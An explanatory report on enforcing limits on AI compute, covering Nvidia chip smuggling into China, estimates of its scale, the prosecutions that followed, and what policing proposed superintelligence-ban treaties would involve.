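The ban had no lasting effect on the global hash rate, which had reached a new record by April 2022, less than a year after the crackdown began. Many miners had shipped their machines abroad, and foreign competitors expanded to take the Chinese miners' share of the rewards.

Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reported that by the end of August 2021 the United States had the largest share of bitcoin mining, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. In the next set of Cambridge data, the United States had 37.84 per cent, Kazakhstan 13.22, Canada 6.48 and Russia 4.66. Kazakhstan's sudden growth did not last, because its grid ran short of electricity and the operator cut off the miners in January 2022.

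Miners moved from China to other countries on a large scale, and mostly legally, because no treaty obliged the United States or Kazakhstan to turn them away. China had wanted them off its own territory, but a government that wanted less mining worldwide would have achieved almost nothing by acting alone.

### Stolen electricity in Malaysia

Malaysia does not ban mining, so the usual offence is stealing electricity. The energy ministry reported in November 2025 that Tenaga Nasional, the main electricity company, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to illegal miners between 2020 and August 2025. Investigators had identified 13,827 sites, an average loss of about 333,000 ringgit ($80,000) per site.

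A utility can detect theft by comparing the power it sends into a district with the total on its customers' meters and looking for the cause when the gap is too wide. This check detects missing electricity, whatever the thief uses it for, so the Malaysian figures provide little information about miners who pay their bills. They do give an idea of how many small sites an enforcement agency may have to deal with. Nearly 14,000 were found in under six years, or about 200 a month, and the losses were still large enough in 2025 for the ministry to report them to parliament.

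## Smuggled Nvidia chips in China

The smuggling of AI chips into China is the closest existing example of the black market that a treaty on AI compute might create. Since October 2022, American law has required a licence to export the best AI chips to China, and smugglers supply some of the buyers who can't get them legally. Estimates of this trade vary widely, but by the end of 2025 it had probably brought several hundred thousand chips into the country.

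### What the American rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and investigates breaches. The controls cover chips above certain performance levels and the servers that contain them. They also apply to re-exports, so a Malaysian company that sends a restricted server on to China without a licence breaks American law.

The first controls on advanced chips came out on 7 October 2022 (BIS 2023). For about a year afterwards, Nvidia could still lawfully sell China two modified chips, the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, and that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Chinese buyers had little reason to pay smugglers while they could order nearly as good chips from Nvidia.

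| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences become compulsory for sending advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits end lawful sales of the A800 and H800 |
| November 2023 | Firms with Chinese headquarters need a licence wherever they operate |
| April 2025 | The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, needs a licence too |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction |
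| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider some stronger chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences become compulsory for shipments to five more countries, and for chips in large data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The January 2026 change, set out in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), ended a presumption that BIS would refuse licenses. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China at half the volume that goes to American users and require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Few sales seem to have followed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although less advanced chips still brought it $2.4 billion from China in its latest quarter.

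Some exporters apparently doubted that the November 2023 rule still applied to Chinese firms abroad, partly because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme that restated some of the older rules. The scheme dated from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the November 2023 rule still applied to these firms.

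### Counting chips that went missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had obtained roughly 1.2 million more by lawful import or domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35 per cent of China's AI compute at the central estimate, 19 per cent at the bottom of the interval and 57 per cent at the top.

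Epoch AI made two estimates of the trade, one from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other from chips reaching buyers in China. For the first, it added up the diversions that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged cases range from six chips, in the case of a college student, to 141,000 H100-equivalents from the server maker Supermicro. The Supermicro case and one of 111,000 from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, make up about nine tenths of the total.

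Epoch AI then adjusted this total in both directions. It reduced the total because an allegation may be false or exaggerated, and because some diverted chips may never have reached China. It raised the total to account for smuggling that nobody has discovered, using a detection rate with a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent. (A footnote gives the top of the range as 60.)

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually reached China, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, 520,000 at 25 per cent, and only about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate from this method is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the interval's width probably comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

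Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on the rates it uses for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier sales from company records. That is reasonable, but the comparison with tax is shaky because tax authorities can audit people at random to learn how much they usually miss, and nobody has done the equivalent for chips.

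### Counting chips on sale

The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves.

A rough calculation using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 raises that to about 143,000. Epoch AI's final estimate for 2024, which combines this method with the first, is 169,000 chips.

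Estimates of the number of sellers come largely from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. A broker can advertise someone else's chips, so the same batch may appear several times.

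Sales seem to have jumped in 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China between April and July, while the H20 was restricted, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI raised its upper limit on a single seller's sales in those months to allow for sellers that large. Using this method, it estimates a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

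Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion method. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated. They may be somewhat related, because both methods rely on evidence about several of the same brokers.

### Other estimates

CNAS had estimated smuggling for 2024 alone. Its announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025), gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI set the three side by side, here in H100-equivalents with 90 per cent intervals:

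| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips, which is 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models, and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, then Nvidia's newest generation.

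The three estimates agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese sellers from CNAS, so a mistake by CNAS would affect all three.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large, on a route that prosecutors also describe, makes the lowest estimates harder to believe, although two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as one country leaving out goods that only pass through its ports.

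### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers from the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment. The indictment, unsealed in March 2026, charges Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice-president; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

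Prosecutors say the three worked through a Southeast Asian firm, identified in the indictment as Company-1. Company-1 ordered servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, and they went on to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Fortune (2026) reports that Company-1 was already Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with purchases of $99.7 million.

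Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often mistake this total for the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, definitely reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it gives no value for shipments outside those weeks. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were smuggled.

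Inspectors who count boxes and read labels can miss the kind of fraud alleged in this case. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff visited a warehouse and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already left for China. In December, just before a Commerce Department visit, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. Switching on a few servers chosen at random would probably have exposed the alleged fraud.

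Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. The four counts include conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large, so the allegations against them are unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

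### Other cases in the United States and Taiwan

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, including the Supermicro one. These cases have led to guilty pleas and some final judgments, and in one the court excluded key evidence. A separate plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100-equivalents believed to have reached China. The plea deal makes this one of the better-documented cases on Epoch AI's list, though it is a small one.

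Other defendants had been charged but not convicted when their arrests were announced. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names four people in a Florida case in which the supposed buyer of the chips was a property company that had never completed a property deal. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* accuses three others of trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company in October 2026 and accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

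The shipments in a Los Angeles case were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and their paperwork appeared valid because exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. Exporters and customs officers might therefore have noticed nothing wrong. The November 2026 rule changes this by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

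In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly entered China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", and that this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers would hold only 592 chips. The case matters more as a sign that Taiwan, where companies make many of these servers, is also willing to prosecute smuggling.

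### Megaspeed and Nvidia's defence

The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker than the evidence about Supermicro. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and that Nvidia had catalogued servers holding about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's list includes the missing 50,000, but its model allows that none of them went to China. If they were all found in storage, the list's total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

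Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that customers often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, which could explain a gap in the count. But Nvidia had come to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to open every box, and Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and that both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

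On the wider trade, Huang admitted that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with every export rule and that the diversion happened far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer".

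Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board about a personal relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, which was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's products. American officials had already pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, as Dent (2026) reported in October in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

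Opioid distributors similarly argued that they had only filled orders from licensed pharmacies. Nvidia's defence is somewhat stronger, because it sells many of its chips to server makers and may never see the final customer's order, whereas McKesson knew exactly what it shipped to Kermit. The defence is less persuasive for very large buyers. One broker in China described a $120 million order so big that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the site, though they were checking whether the customer had installed the equipment properly.

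### What the enforcers can do

BIS depends heavily on *end-use checks*, visits to confirm that a buyer still has the goods and uses them as the licence or order stated. In the Supermicro case, officials carried out a check after BIS had become suspicious enough to hold shipments to Company-1, but the defendants prepared for it by stocking a warehouse with dummy servers. They could certainly afford to, since their scheme handled $2.5 billion of servers. Dennis (2026) complains in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that the agency works with a fraction of the money involved in the smuggling it polices.

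Conspiring to break the export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, while conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States each carry up to five. Actual sentences will probably be much shorter, and they come late. The Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), but prosecutors did not unseal charges until nearly two and a half years later, and Sun's sentencing date is almost four years after the scheme began. Chips lose much of their value in that time as newer ones appear, so the buyer may have had most of the benefit before any court acts.

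American officials also have little direct power over people in other countries. They can charge a broker in Taiwan or Malaysia, but they need the local government's help to make an arrest. They have more influence over firms that want to keep buying American chips. BIS can refuse those firms licences, and Nvidia can refuse to supply them, as it now does with Megaspeed.

### The Chip Security Act

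Congress may soon give BIS a way to check on chips after they leave the country. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but the day before, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. Two other measures would go with it, including a ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

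Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three methods in the draft: inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips. A signal can narrow down a chip's location without relying on the owner's word. Data in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds, it can't be more than 500 kilometres away, because that time covers the trip in both directions. A chip in China could not answer that fast. A slow answer proves less, since a congested network also causes delays.

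The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia then announced on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits.

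Much would depend on which method the Commerce Department chose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version counts periodic audits as a security mechanism, does not require short notice for them, and gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. The criticism of announced audits seems right, given that Company-1's warehouse had been prepared for its visitors. Tracking also would not cover the several hundred thousand chips probably already in China unless their owners installed the software.

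### A ban that stops at China's border

Sending the chips to China violates American law, but selling them there is legal under Chinese law. Sellers can advertise online, show photographs of their stock and sue customers. Buyers don't risk being arrested or having their chips seized by the Chinese police. The risk falls on the people who obtain the chips and get them across the border, and it largely ends once the chips arrive. By contrast, most of the mark-up on cocaine comes after it reaches the country where people use it. The chips resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

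China has no treaty obligation to help stop the smuggling. Under the Single Convention, two governments whose records of a morphine shipment differ must explain the difference, but China and Malaysia have no such duty to account for $3.2 billion of servers. The missing exports were discovered only because China recorded the goods as ordinary imports.

After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, probably in part to make its companies buy Chinese ones. Customs officers enforcing such a rule could, in principle, also stop chips smuggled in violation of American export controls. There is little sign that this has hurt the market for smuggled chips. Demand for them seemed to fall when the H20 was about to return, and Epoch AI could not tell whether it recovered once China kept the H20 out. Restricting the weaker, lawful H20 may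 help smugglers, since a company that can't buy one has more reason to look for a smuggled B200.

### Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Until November 2026 such rentals were generally lawful, provided the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not intend a forbidden use, so Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves them out.

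Nobody knows how much US computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is slightly above Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, and the upper one is more than half of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that it attributes to the main American cloud companies. The upper figure is best read as the limit of what is possible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't learn how China uses American chips unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

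The November 2026 rule requires a licence for some of this renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that exporters now need one if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would do about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or about one seventy-sixth of the computing that went into Grok 4.

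An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between several buildings that it runs as one system. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the change will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in places like Malaysia and Thailand. BIS also made claims about whether some earlier rental deals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge.

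Enforcing the rental rule will require different evidence from a smuggling case. Location data can correctly show that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre while a Chinese company uses it. To find a breach, investigators need to know who the customer is, who owns it, and how much of the data centre's computing power it uses. Most of those records belong to the company that collects the rent.

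## Proposed treaty limits on AI compute: what they would ask of police

American export controls try to keep advanced chips out of particular countries. A treaty limit on AI would also apply inside the countries that signed it, and those with the most chips would have the most to police. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to stop anyone from building *artificial superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction.

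Under one draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people carried on using existing models. The proposal acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for this, but the draft is specific enough to work out what national authorities would have to do.

### What the draft would forbid

The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to use methods from an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and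 Scher and colleagues would rather stop too early than too late.

A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. No police force could collect all the copies, so the draft lets people keep using these models and is meant only to prevent large changes to them.

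The draft also limits hardware, which inspectors can find more easily than a training run. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24, so someone who stayed within the hardware limit could evade monitoring fairly easily but would take far longer to break the ban itself.

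### Finding chips that people already own

Governments would start with the biggest clusters. The table shows the draft's timetable and how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a forbidden run.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registering it | Time needed for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
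| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. But the timetable, from an appendix, conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster over the limit. If two years is realistic, many governments would be in breach for more than a year.

On the first day, officials would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Most of these sites could keep running with monitors installed. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a secure facility.

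After that, much of the work would be checking paperwork. Owners would have to declare their clusters, and the authorities would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. If the records listed 400 H100s sold to a company that declared only 240, investigators would ask about the other 160 and follow any resale to the next buyer. The company couldn't simply say the chips had broken, because under the draft, broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. Later transfers would need 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body, much as morphine shipments need import and export authorisations.

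Sales records help trace chips only if they name the real buyer, which they allegedly didn't in the Supermicro case. Chips already smuggled into China would be especially hard to trace this way.

For clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, Scher and colleagues rate stings and black-market monitoring among the most useful tools. Police would pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips and watch smuggling networks, informal dealers and the repair trade. Each country would have to run its own stings, because undercover work in another country raises problems of sovereignty.

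Governments could also pay chip owners to cooperate. They might buy chips, including broken ones, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into a monitored facility. The United States might have to pay anyway, since its constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Buying chips would be expensive, but owners who can sell to the government at a fair price have less reason to look for an illegal buyer.

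### Checking that governments are really looking

Because a government might search half-heartedly or run a secret project of its own, the draft would let other countries request a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But an executive council must approve every inspection by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

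They also rely heavily on whistleblowers. The draft forbids retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop someone from reporting a breach, and requires countries to offer asylum to informants and their families. It doesn't promise them money, which some governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country. Scher and colleagues think whistleblowers would be more useful for exposing another government's secret project than for finding private clusters at home, where police have better tools.

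A breach could have far more serious consequences than the recommended embargo that the Single Convention allows. The AI draft begins with sanctions, but as a last resort it lets countries sabotage or seize AI hardware, or destroy it by military force. These measures can target private groups as well as states, so if a government's police overlooked a private project, foreign forces could act on its territory.

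### Penalties and the monitoring of researchers

Better training methods can make up for a shortage of chips, so the draft also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The ban includes work on more efficient AI chips. Each country would need an agency to tell researchers in neighbouring fields what is banned and to punish those who break the rules.

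The draft would require penalties to be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but like the Single Convention, it leaves the details to national law. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The number of people the agency would have to watch depends on how broadly it defines the group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations.

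The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a gentler precedent. It helped former Soviet nuclear researchers find peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their skills. A similar program for AI researchers would probably cost more per person, because the leading companies pay so much, but it would leave the police with fewer people to worry about.

### The American bill and its prison terms

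In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. The bill has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to get around the bill's prohibitions. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the firm.

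Twenty years is also the maximum prison sentence for conspiring to break American export-control law. Dissolution is probably the stronger threat to a large company, because even a small chance of it puts the whole business at risk. Dissolution would do little to deter a secret group with no lawful business to lose.

The bill defines its offences by what an AI system can do, whereas the draft treaty's limits are mostly based on counts of chips and FLOP. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Prosecutors could charge people who acted recklessly as well as those who broke the law on purpose.

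Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason seems to have read the bill correctly, although people who want to halt advanced AI may not see outlawing these models as a flaw.

A limit based on abilities would be harder for police and prosecutors to apply. An inspector can count the chips in a room, but to prove that a model can "greatly accelerate" research, prosecutors would need tests and expert witnesses, and the defence would bring its own. The ban on possession could also reach very many people if a model that anyone can download turned out to have one of the traits. Scher and colleagues decided that policing the use of such models wasn't feasible. Casar has since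 called for a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The current bill uses the term for this, "recursive self-improvement", only once and doesn't define it.

### Which sites inspectors could find

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can get before enforcement stops working. They are most confident about new chips. Production depends on a single Taiwanese manufacturer, three makers of the special memory that AI chips need, and ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. Officials could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and halt production at any factory where they couldn't do this.

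They also think authorities can control declared sites, even small ones. If inspectors aren't sure what the chips are doing, they can have the power switched off and check that it stays off. Watching more sites costs more, but the method works at any size.

Undeclared sites are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that authorities could find most of them down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones would be much harder to find. They base this figure mainly on satellite images. A program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in such images identified all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

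Four misses are very few, but they have a plausible physical explanation. A 10-megawatt site sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a modest building looks unusual. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

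Electricity use is a less distinctive clue. A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 megawatts day and night, but bitcoin mines, paper mills and smelters do that too. A site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, would resemble millions of ordinary American businesses. Police near Birmingham had the same difficulty telling one use from another when they raided a suspected cannabis farm and found a bitcoin mine.

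Ownership records narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips, and probably far fewer, since the missing chips are presumably scattered among many owners.

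The 10,000 figure is uncertain in both directions. It comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Their analysis also covers only what is technically possible. They don't examine legal barriers (such as American limits on searching electricity records), commercial barriers or sovereignty concerns, though they say these may limit enforcement sooner than the technology does. They also don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation. Detection did not ensure enforcement in Afghanistan, where poppy fields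 were easy to see from space for years before a government was willing and able to clear them.

### How the choice of threshold changes the work

Satellites can reliably pick out 10,000 H100-equivalents, but whether that is small enough depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft by Scher and colleagues with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column below shows how long 1,000 H100-equivalents would take to break each ban. Both that column and the conversion of the hardware limits are based on 10^15 operations a second per H100.

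| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Hardware licensed or monitored above (H100-equivalents) | Time for 1,000 H100-equivalents to break the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 | 12 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | 4 months |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 100 | 32 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1,000 | 32 years |

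Under the strictest draft, a site too small for satellites to find reliably could complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks. Police would have to find it through sales records, informants and stings, probably before the run began. If the ban were set at 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run would take even 10,000 H100-equivalents more than three years, so anyone in a hurry would need a site large enough to attract attention. Miotti and colleagues would also ban clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents outright, as would Aguirre above about 100,000.

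The higher ceilings are easier to police partly because they forbid much less. Grok 4 used about half of 10^27 FLOP, so a licensed developer could still train a model like it. The harder task would then be enforcing the licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach in four months. Scher and colleagues set their ban lower because they think models well below 10^27 FLOP might be dangerous. If they are right, raising the limit to avoid searching for small sites could permit dangerous models.

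### The argument over policing and liberty

Some critics think that enforcing a ban on AI development could do more harm than the ban prevents. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a ban with no end date would need very extensive policing worldwide. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, warns in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would push research underground, where people would probably be less careful about safety.

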